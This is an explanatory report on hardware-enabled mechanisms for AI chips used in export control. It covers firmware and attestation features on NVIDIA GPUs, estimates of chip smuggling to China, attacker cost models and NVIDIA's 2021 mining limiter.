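# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chips: early versions in firmware and software, and what hardware versions add to security

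## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are and which chip features they use

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that uses security features of an AI chip, or of the equipment around it, to verify or limit how people use the chip. AI chips here are the data-centre accelerators that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA dominates their design. Such a mechanism could let an exporter confirm that a chip is still in the country its buyer named, or let a regulator disable a stolen chip.

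In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define hardware-enabled mechanisms as those that rely on functionality embedded in the hardware that develops and runs AI systems. They point out that these mechanisms don't always require new hardware, because a firmware or driver update may be enough if the chip already has the features the update needs. Their definition also includes network cards and switches, because training a large model depends on fast links between chips as well as on the chips themselves.

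Most people have used devices with similar mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. iPhones block apps that Apple has not authorised. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many video games use a trusted platform module, a security device in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. The phone and the game are closer parallels to AI chips, because the person holding the device may want to defeat the check. An AI chip's owner may want to do the same, but may be a company or a state with a laboratory. CNAS warns that designers of commercial versions do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

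Export controls prompted the first detailed proposals for AI chips. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules and extended licence requirements to dozens of other countries. With the 2023 update, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and said it could exempt chips that had them. Two publications on such mechanisms followed in January 2024. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published on 8 January, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced "on-chip governance". They argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had much of the required functionality, and proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip, with firmware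 updates as an early stage. The research organisation RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on 18 January. Its title, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, includes 3A090 and 4A090, the export classes from which the proposed technology might exempt a chip.

O'Gara and colleagues sort the possible functions into four.

- Verifiable training and inference: the chip produces signed measurements of its work, such as the amount of computation in a training run. An auditor can rely on them without seeing the model or the data.
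- Verifiable cluster configuration: the equipment shows how many chips high-speed links connect, which bears on how large a model the owner could train. A regulator could also cap that number.
- Location verification: the chip helps an outside party establish roughly where it is, so that an exporter can detect diversion.
- Offline licensing: the chip works only while it holds an unused, signed licence for a set amount of computation, and then stops or slows down until it receives another.

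Licensing limits a chip by design. The other functions mainly produce evidence, and somebody has to decide what follows from it.

### Where a mechanism can sit

An AI chip sits in a server, called the host, which has its own ordinary processor and operating system. A designer can put a mechanism in any of four layers: software on the host, the driver, the chip's firmware, or the physical circuits and enclosure. The layers differ mainly in how much the machine's owner can tamper with them.

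Operators already run host management software that shows in detail how they have configured a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues think such software may be the simplest solution for a cooperative operator, but they doubt that it could securely enforce a restriction, because tampering with it might take very little effort. Whoever administers the host can stop the software, edit it, or feed it false readings.

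A driver is the part of the host's operating system that passes work to the GPU. It is closer to the chip, but it still runs on a processor that the owner controls. The operating system can check a driver's signature before loading it. This protects the owner from malicious code, but it does little to stop an owner who wants to load a modified driver, because the owner also chooses the operating system. Anyone may modify the open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs in the Linux kernel.

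Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip's own controllers. The chip's maker signs this code and can update it. The owner can refuse an update or try to reinstall an older version, but cannot write a new version that the chip will accept. This is why most serious proposals for an early mechanism use firmware.

The last layer consists of circuits and enclosures, which the maker fixes at manufacture. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) contrasts a firmware off-switch, the quickest to deploy, with one built from thousands of small security blocks spread through a future chip's circuits. Spreading out the blocks leaves a physical attacker no single point to target.

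A mechanism usually involves several layers. In a location check, for example, a program on the host might relay the messages while the chip signs the answer. This is harmless as long as the program cannot forge anything, so it matters which layer performs the check and which layers only carry data.

### One chip from the factory to a signed report

Hardware-enabled mechanisms rely mainly on five chip features: a device key, secure boot, rollback protection, secure non-volatile memory and remote attestation. Each feature depends on others in the list, and following one chip is the easiest way to see how. NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, is the best documented.

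NVIDIA burns a private identity key, called the device key, into the fuses of every H100. The key is different for each chip, and the fuses are tiny elements that a current can alter once and permanently. Only the private key can produce the chip's signatures, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. NVIDIA uses the public key to issue a certificate for the chip, which lets others verify that NVIDIA made it. This system is secure only if the private key stays inside the chip. If an owner could read the key and load it onto a second chip, the second chip could impersonate the first from anywhere in the world. O'Gara and colleagues name this as a way to defeat location checks.

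Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the chip run only firmware signed by its maker. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor inside the GPU starts first, running code from read-only memory. It works independently of the host and has finished starting up by the time the driver is ready to communicate with it. The driver then sends it a single message containing the address of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware, which then authenticates and launches the GPU's main firmware.

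The owner controls the driver that delivers the code, but the driver cannot make bad code pass the signature check if the chip holds a fixed reference for recognising NVIDIA's public key. The key arrives in the same message as the code, so without that reference an attacker could send their own code with a matching key. The kernel documentation does not describe how the chip recognises the key. However, NVIDIA states in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

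A signature shows who released the firmware, but every version that NVIDIA ever signed still has a valid signature, including versions it no longer wants anyone to run. If version 10 introduces a restriction, an owner who dislikes it can reinstall version 9, and secure boot will accept it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 10, the chip rejects version 9.

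Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, points out that releasing new firmware does not disable the old version. The old version keeps working until someone advances the chip's counter, either in the factory or when the owner installs the update. If version 10 turns out to have a security hole, an owner can exploit it for as long as the chip lasts on any chip whose counter has not moved past version 10, even after version 11 is published.

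NVIDIA has published little about rollback. Petrie quotes a product brief for a version of the H100, which attributes "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" to a component called the CEC. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers firmware for HGX Hopper systems, which combine several GPUs. For users of NVIDIA's secure modes, it lists rollback from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported", which could mean that a counter blocks the rollback or only that NVIDIA will not help if it goes wrong.

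The counter must be stored in secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory also keeps its contents without power, but the owner can rewrite it. Signing the stored record does not stop the owner from restoring an old one. The owner can copy the memory while the counter stands at 9, let the update raise it to 10, and then write the old copy back. The old record's signature is still valid because the record was correct when it was signed. Fuses prevent this because nobody can reverse a blown fuse.

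Fuse space is limited. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and a licensing scheme that must remember which licences a chip has used up would need some of the same bits. He infers that the H100 has suitable memory, because rollback protection could not work without it, and notes that NVIDIA has not published how much is free. The inference seems right, but it doesn't show where the memory is. The brief attributes rollback protection to the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start from it, while the kernel documentation describes the security processor as the *internal* root of trust. If the rollback counter is in a companion part on the board, an attacker with physical access could target it more easily than if it were on the GPU itself.

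Not all persistent storage on a GPU is secure in this sense. The Linux kernel documentation describes a set of configuration values, including those for confidential computing and for the links between chips, that software can change without a firmware update and that the GPU applies again at later start-ups. Because the host can change these values, they cannot serve as a limit on the owner.

At this point, the chip is running NVIDIA-signed firmware at or above the minimum version. Remote attestation gives someone elsewhere evidence of this in a signed report that identifies the chip and the firmware it is running. On the H100, the exchange works roughly as follows.

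1. The driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware and requests a report, including a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
2. The GPU gathers its measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and of important settings, and signs them. The signature traces back to the device key.
3. The party that wants the evidence, called the verifier, checks the signature against NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked this chip's certificate.
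4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release.

NVIDIA runs an online service that acts as the verifier. A site with no outside connection can run the verification locally, but may then rely on an out-of-date list of revoked certificates.

A chip can fail a check without having been attacked. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses. This legitimate repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA had to warn customers that drivers older than r550.127.05 would report a mismatch on a healthy chip. Across a hundred thousand chips, a regulator who treated every mismatch as tampering would accuse many honest owners.

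The attestation report shows which firmware the chip is running at that moment, but a chip that runs version 10 today may still be able to load version 9 tomorrow. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the value of the rollback counter, and acknowledges that NVIDIA may have to add it. A second limit is that NVIDIA built attestation for customers who rent a GPU in someone else's data centre and want to know that it is genuine before they entrust data to it. If the check fails, they don't use the GPU. When an exporter or regulator requests the report, the chip's owner may prefer not to provide it, and the mechanism then works only if refusing has a consequence.

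### What NVIDIA documents for each generation of chips

These features arrived over several generations, so a mechanism that depends on all of them cannot work on every chip already in use. According to NVIDIA, authentication of start-up firmware began with the V100, a Volta chip. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, the ability to revoke firmware, and countermeasures against attackers who disturb a chip's operation to make it skip a check. Hopper added the on-chip root of trust and the measured, attested start-up. An A100, which is an Ampere chip, can therefore reject unsigned firmware, but on NVIDIA's account it lacks the measured start-up that a signed report of this kind describes. Its start-up is also more complex, because the driver has to coordinate several controllers, while Hopper needs only one message.

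Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, keeps the same security processor and the same sequence, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe signed firmware and attestation the same way for both. NVIDIA (2026) also documents attestation for its BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8 network devices, which matters for verifying how an owner has wired a cluster.

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power use, all of which would be useful for measuring training. But these counters lack the protection that a hardware-enabled mechanism would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates reusing them as the cheapest approach to metering and the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware interfaces. NVIDIA also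 switches the counters off in its full confidential-computing mode, which isolates and encrypts a customer's workload, because the readings could reveal what the workload is doing. A chip that combines metering with confidentiality will have to keep the counters running without exposing their readings.

Outside assurance of chip security is limited. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed validation at Level 2 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Corsec is a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation. O'Gara and colleagues look to the higher Levels 3 and 4 when they discuss enclosures that would detect and react to a break-in.

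In its white papers on confidential computing, NVIDIA promises resistance to software attacks, software rollback, and "basic" physical attacks, meaning devices clipped onto the connections between components to read the traffic. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A customer renting a GPU from a reputable cloud company can tolerate these exclusions, but they are serious for an export control, because the owner of a diverted chip can disconnect it from the network whenever a query arrives and can spend unlimited time in a laboratory trying to read the key from its fuses.

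## Deciding which adversaries the mechanism must stop

NVIDIA's exclusions matter a great deal against some adversaries and hardly at all against others, so a designer has to choose early which adversaries the mechanism must stop. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states with semiconductor laboratories. These categories work for attacks on the chip itself, but they are less useful for describing people who evade export controls without tampering with the chip, who account for most known smuggling cases.

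### What each adversary wants and can do

The least capable adversary is a thief or small reseller with no technical skill, who holds the chip briefly before selling it and can only move it and lie about it. There are many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China by a research group that tracks computing power, cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. It also lists a college student who handled six chips. Even a weak mechanism could ruin this business if the buyer can't undo it either.

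A smuggling network wants to resell thousands of chips at a profit, and can hire engineers to defeat the mechanism. It has physical access to the chips from the warehouse until they reach the buyer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes a similar group as its main adversary, a secret non-state project with perhaps a billion dollars and hardware expertise that is trying to unlock chips in bulk. Ansari thinks such a group could use commercially available tools to work out a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks a licence.

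A cloud firm that hides its customers poses a different problem, because its chips may be exactly where the export licence requires them to be. The firm wants rental income and owns the chips for their whole working life. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking a chip's location by mobile network, assumes an operator who controls the host software, network, power supply and building. A Chinese developer can rent from such a firm without any chip crossing a border. Epoch notes that US rules generally permit this, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called it unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location verification will not catch this kind of rental, so a designer who has to stop it needs evidence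 about users or workloads.

A state with a hardware laboratory wants the computing power itself. Unlike most other adversaries, it can strip off a chip's packaging, probe the wiring, and cut or redraw circuits with a focused ion beam. It can practise on as many chips as it manages to buy or smuggle. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, which would be in every chip of a production run.

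It also matters whether the state minds being caught. *Embedded Off-Switches* covers a state that unlocks chips openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about verifying agreements between countries, also covers secret tampering inside a data centre that the other side knows about. Tamper evidence (physical protection that shows a break-in afterwards) could deter a state that wants to look compliant, but it does little against a state whose smuggled chips no inspector will see.

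An insider at the chip maker or the regulator, who wants money or works for one of the other adversaries, may be able to sign firmware or issue licences without ever touching a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists theft of authorisation keys among the possible attacks. A stolen firmware-signing key would work on every chip that accepts it, however well the maker had shielded the circuits.

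One public case involves insiders at a server maker, though none involves a chip maker's signing keys. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they deceived the company's compliance team. No court has ruled on these allegations.

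### How many chips smugglers divert

Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch reached this estimate using two methods. The first tracks chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch listed allegations from indictments and press investigations, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for false or overstated claims and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. The second looks at the market inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and computes the total to produce a range of results. The supply-chain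 method gave a median of about 530,000 and the market method about 700,000.

The two methods roughly agree, but both rest on guesses. The most important guess is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch's median estimate is about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch gives the 90% range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA could find the equivalent of only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch listed the missing 50,000 as possible diversion. In April 2026 Epoch treated the two cases as separate. On 8 December, prosecutors added a defendant to the Super Micro case and alleged that the group had diverted servers for Megaspeed and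 its customers (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the two entries include some of the same chips, Epoch's total for known cases is too high.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found far smaller quantities. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These totals are compatible with Epoch's because C4ADS counted only chips named in documents, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are more useful for identifying the buyers.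 Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and they bought the chips as part of much larger contracts.

Prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them before a government inspection. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

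The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million worth of servers. Rajaraman and colleagues say investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

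The New York Times found some of the machines in China. It traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to three Chinese companies by matching serial numbers in loan filings with the makers' websites, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Huang is a former Megaspeed executive. Most of the servers held H100s or H200s, and 28 held the newer Blackwell chips.

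NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that NVIDIA had found no evidence of diversion to China. In his written testimony, Huang maintains that NVIDIA sold no restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He mentions new tracking software but concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. His admission that smuggling happens is more credible because it goes against NVIDIA's interest, but it doesn't narrow Epoch's range.

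None of these accounts describes an attack on a chip's security. The smugglers did not need one, because a diverted GPU works as well in Shanghai as in Singapore. Once a mechanism changes that, smuggling networks will have a reason to hire engineers, so their past skills are a poor guide to what they could do then.

### When an attack pays

A laboratory that breaks one chip has shown that an attack is possible. For a smuggler the attack also has to make money, and that depends on how many chips it can unlock and at what cost. It pays when

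F/N + v < g

where F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips, v is the extra cost of attacking each chip, and g is the gain from each chip unlocked. If v is less than g, the attack breaks even when N reaches F/(g − v). If v is more than g, every extra chip adds to the loss.

In an example with invented figures, an attack costs $5 million to develop and each unlocked chip brings in $10,000. A software attack that costs another $500 per chip breaks even at about 526 chips. An attack that needs $15,000 of laboratory work per chip never breaks even.

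| Chips unlocked | Result at $500 per chip | Result at $15,000 per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | loss of $4.05 million | loss of $5.5 million |
| 526 | about zero | loss of $7.6 million |
| 10,000 | gain of $90 million | loss of $55 million |

The gain of $10,000 is close to the margin of one real broker, called Mike in Epoch's list, whose 4,800 chips were priced at $180 million from the manufacturer and $230 million on resale, a difference of about $10,400 each. That margin is the right figure for a network deciding whether to buy chips. For a thief, who paid nothing, or a network that has already bought chips that are now locked, the gain is nearly the whole resale price, about $48,000 per chip. At that gain, the $15,000 attack breaks even at about 152 chips.

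Export policy also changes how much smugglers gain. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months of 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier rules. The US decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China should reduce the gain from smuggling that model.

Development cost is a weaker defence than cost per chip, because an attacker pays it only once and can then share the method. Somebody who finds a flaw in firmware can sell it to another network or to the unskilled reseller, who pays only for a copy. The cost per chip recurs with every chip and includes failures. If chips cost $48,000 each and the attacker ruins one in ten, failures add more than $5,000 to the cost of each success. Device keys help because extracting one gives the attacker only that chip's identity,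 so the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip. A stolen signing key is the worst case for the defender, because the development cost F might be one bribe, the cost per chip v is almost nothing, and the number of chips N includes every chip that accepts the key.

This is why a mechanism can be worth having even if somebody can defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald likewise consider verification useful as long as it makes evasion more costly.

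Scale also makes the defender's job easier. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) argued that a leading AI lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would seriously hinder China's labs. An inspector therefore needs to detect large-scale diversion but doesn't need to find every missing chip. If M of S chips are missing, the number of random checks needed to find at least one of them with probability p is ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − M/S). For 10,000 missing chips in a stock of a million, about 230 checks give 90% confidence. The calculation assumes that owners cannot fake a check, but the dummy servers were meant to do that.

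### Why a state may attack anyway

The formula applies to an attacker who wants to profit from each chip. A state that wants the computing power may not care about the chip's resale price in Shenzhen. Using the $15,000 attack on 10,000 chips would cost $155 million, including development. A smuggler would lose money, but a state might accept the extra cost, which is about 6% of the alleged $2.5 billion of Super Micro purchases. CNAS draws a parallel with Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods.

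A state should still pay no more to unlock a chip than the same computing would cost from the next-best source, which might be a foreign cloud, Chinese-made chips, or whatever chips US rules allow it to import. That limit rises as governments close these other routes, so success elsewhere in export control would make attacks on the mechanism more attractive.

Time may constrain a state more than money does. If unlocking each chip took a day on a laboratory machine (another invented figure), ten machines would need about 2.7 years to unlock 10,000 chips. CNAS estimated that performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, so the last chips would be well out of date by the time they were unlocked. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes a design meant to slow the work further by requiring thousands of precise edits to each chip. Slowness offers much less protection when a state needs only one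 chip, as it might to steal the weights of a model running on it.

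## Why the first version can be a software or firmware update

A software or firmware update could stop an unskilled reseller and raise costs for a smuggling network years before new hardware is ready. It will not stop a state with a laboratory, because it cannot add physical protection to a chip that lacks it. Supporters of starting with an update give four reasons: it arrives sooner, it can reach chips already sold, the maker can correct it, and much of the work carries over to the hardware version. The claim about chips already sold is the weakest, because their owners can refuse the update.

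### How much sooner an update could arrive

| What has to happen | Estimated time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of concept for licensing in firmware | 3 months | Petrie |
| Sturdier firmware version | 6 months | Petrie |
| Firmware deployed | within 12 months | Petrie |
| Chips hardened against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| Changes to all leading chip designs | 1 to 4 years | *Technical Options* |
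| Older chips no longer useful for frontier AI development | a further 2.7 to 3.9 years | *Technical Options* |

At the optimistic end, the first hardened chips could be ready only six months after the firmware, but older chips would still do most of the computing. Adding the last two rows gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work until chips with the new hardware displace the others in frontier development. If the growth in computing power slows, the transition will take longer because old chips will stay useful for longer.

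More than twelve months have passed since Petrie published his twelve-month estimate in 2024, but what NVIDIA has shipped is more modest. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install on the host. The software reports on a company's GPUs, including which country they are in. NVIDIA confirmed that it has no kill switch to disable them, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. NVIDIA said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026.

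The engineering estimate assumed that a manufacturer wanted to build the mechanism, so the delay is better evidence about manufacturers' willingness than about whether the estimate was wrong. The estimate was still a rough guess by someone without access to the chips' internal designs.

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips. He says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do this, though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) contrasts his account with a March 2026 public statement from the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, that called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster is recalling private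 conversations about his own bill, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Still, NVIDIA now has a tool that reports location, which makes his account easy to believe. His account is only weak evidence that licensing firmware is feasible, because that firmware would have to stop a chip as well as report on it.

### Which chips an update reaches

Firmware can reach some additional chips without any cooperation from existing owners, because the maker can start loading it at the factory before the new hardware is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker sells a million chips a year, and that the firmware is ready after one year and the new hardware after three. The factory will have loaded the firmware onto two million chips by the time the first hardware version ships.

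Chips sold before the firmware existed are harder to update. The owners of chips already smuggled into China have strong reasons to refuse an update, and the old firmware will keep working because the rollback counters will not have changed.

An update can cover chips that are still in legal hands but might be diverted later. If the lawful owner has installed the new firmware and blocked the old version, the restriction stays on the chip when it is resold or stolen. An update is therefore most useful before diversion, and each month of delay leaves more chips that it will never cover.

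Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Hopper chips can already produce signed reports for NVIDIA's confidential-computing customers, so the limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chips. Most of the servers that The New York Times traced to Chinese companies held Hopper chips, so this attestation would not work on them. Fleet Intelligence also covered few GPUs in November 2026, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

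### Host software, driver or firmware

Host software is the quickest to build, and an outside company can write it without the chip maker's help. *Technical Options* describes how such software can produce evidence that an owner would struggle to forge. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the processor protects. The processor and the GPU use keys they hold to sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and then of the code and data that followed. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on versions of this in 2025.

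Host software can verify but not enforce, because the owner can still run something else and keep no record. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has the same limit. According to NVIDIA, a small program on the host streams readings to a cloud service, which checks the GPU's integrity by remote attestation. The program is open source and changes nothing on the host, which should make it easier for a cautious operator to accept, but the GPU keeps computing if the operator removes it.

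A driver's advantage over both alternatives is that it handles work on its way to the GPU, so it is a natural place to tell one kind of computation from another. But owners can modify drivers or keep old ones, so a limit in the driver needs a lower layer that blocks modified or outdated drivers.

Firmware can stop the chip, and secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. This approach therefore depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. *Technical Options* notes that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, so if the GPU maker refused to help, a regulator might get help from the maker of another component. Firmware on a proprietary chip would also be harder for outside auditors to check than firmware on a small processor built for the purpose, and it remains open to some physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage during the signature check.

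The first version can run as host software if its purpose is to collect evidence from owners who want to keep buying chips, as long as the chip itself signs the important parts of that evidence. If its purpose is to make a stolen chip useless, the restriction has to be in firmware.

### Correcting mistakes: NVIDIA's 2021 mining limit

A maker can patch a fault in firmware, whereas a fault in a chip's circuits can last as long as the chip. In Petrie's procedure, the maker releases a patch and has owners raise the rollback counter. NVIDIA has tried something similar on a product that many people wanted to unlock.

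In early 2021, people were buying up gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid miners for running huge numbers of trial calculations. NVIDIA responded by announcing that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

NVIDIA did not apply its limit on Ethereum mining speed to cards already on the market. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, explained that it had little choice, because miners could keep using their existing drivers. They also doubted that the limit would last on the new RTX 3060, since miners could use a single cracked driver on every card. An NVIDIA spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*, replied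 that the limit also relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware (its BIOS).

The limit first failed after less than a month. In March, NVIDIA accidentally released a development driver without the full limiting code, which let some owners mine at full speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver. NVIDIA did not say how, but Smith guessed that it had blown a fuse or two so that new cards would reject older BIOS versions, and that the newer BIOS would require the newer driver. Cards sold before mid-May could still use the leaked driver.

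The leaked driver was numbered 470.05, and the repaired one, though newer, was numbered 466.27. A lockout that compared only those numbers would have let the leaked driver through, so the counter that blocks old versions has to be separate from the version number.

In May 2021 NVIDIA extended the limit to nearly all of its RTX 30 series. Developers of mining software soon found ways around it and eventually unlocked the cards completely, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA dropped the limit from its drivers soon afterwards, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported.

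This is a discouraging precedent, though only part of it applies to AI chips. As with other software attacks, a few developers created the workaround and everyone else downloaded it. But a licensing scheme would be technically easier to build, because a licence only has to switch the chip on or off, while the mining limit had to recognise one kind of computation among many. For this reason, Petrie thinks the changes would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's in 2021. If the check is entirely in signed firmware, the owner also can't bypass it by editing a driver. But a smuggler would gain far more from unlocking an H100 than a miner did from unlocking a gaming card.

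The accidental release is more worrying because moving to firmware does not prevent it. Petrie proposes thorough testing before each release. That takes time, which is a reason to use his three-month version in a laboratory rather than ship it to customers.

### What carries over to new hardware

A firmware version and a hardware version could use the same licence file. The chip would behave the same way for its owner, so Petrie expects the legal framework and the approval process to be nearly identical. He would have the chip maker distribute licences over its existing servers, but have a regulator decide whether to grant them, because the maker might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity.

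Much of this is slow administrative work. Someone has to guard the signing keys, decide who qualifies and answer applications. CNAS adds that any such scheme needs a way to track who owns each chip, and some form of inspection. An agency that starts with firmware can find and correct mistakes in these procedures while the hardware is still being designed.

Some of the engineering can also be reused in later hardware versions. *Technical Options* suggests developing automated checks of AI workloads in host software first and moving them later to a dedicated processor, provided that the processor has access to the same information. Confidence in security is harder to transfer, because years without a known break in the firmware would be almost no evidence that a new enclosure can resist drilling.

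### Getting owners to install it

New chips are the simple case. The factory loads the firmware and sets the rollback counter, and the buyer never has a choice.

For chips already sold, Petrie would prefer a law that compels the update. If that isn't possible, he suggests making the update a condition of the "presumption of approval", under which the Commerce Department grants some buyers export licences by default. The maker could also withdraw the warranty from chips without the update. In each case, the owner would prove compliance with an attestation report, ideally including the rollback counter.

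These levers work on different people. Export permission matters to a company that wants next year's chips, and losing it could hurt the company much more than the inconvenience of an update. A warranty matters to an owner who can send a failed GPU back, which the buyer of a smuggled one probably can't. A law works only on people it can be enforced against. None of these levers works on a smuggler who already has the chips and doesn't expect to deal with NVIDIA again.

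NVIDIA has begun to use its position as seller. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, but it gave no start date. Bloomberg sees the wider compliance programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The requirement fits the pattern above, since neoclouds must keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

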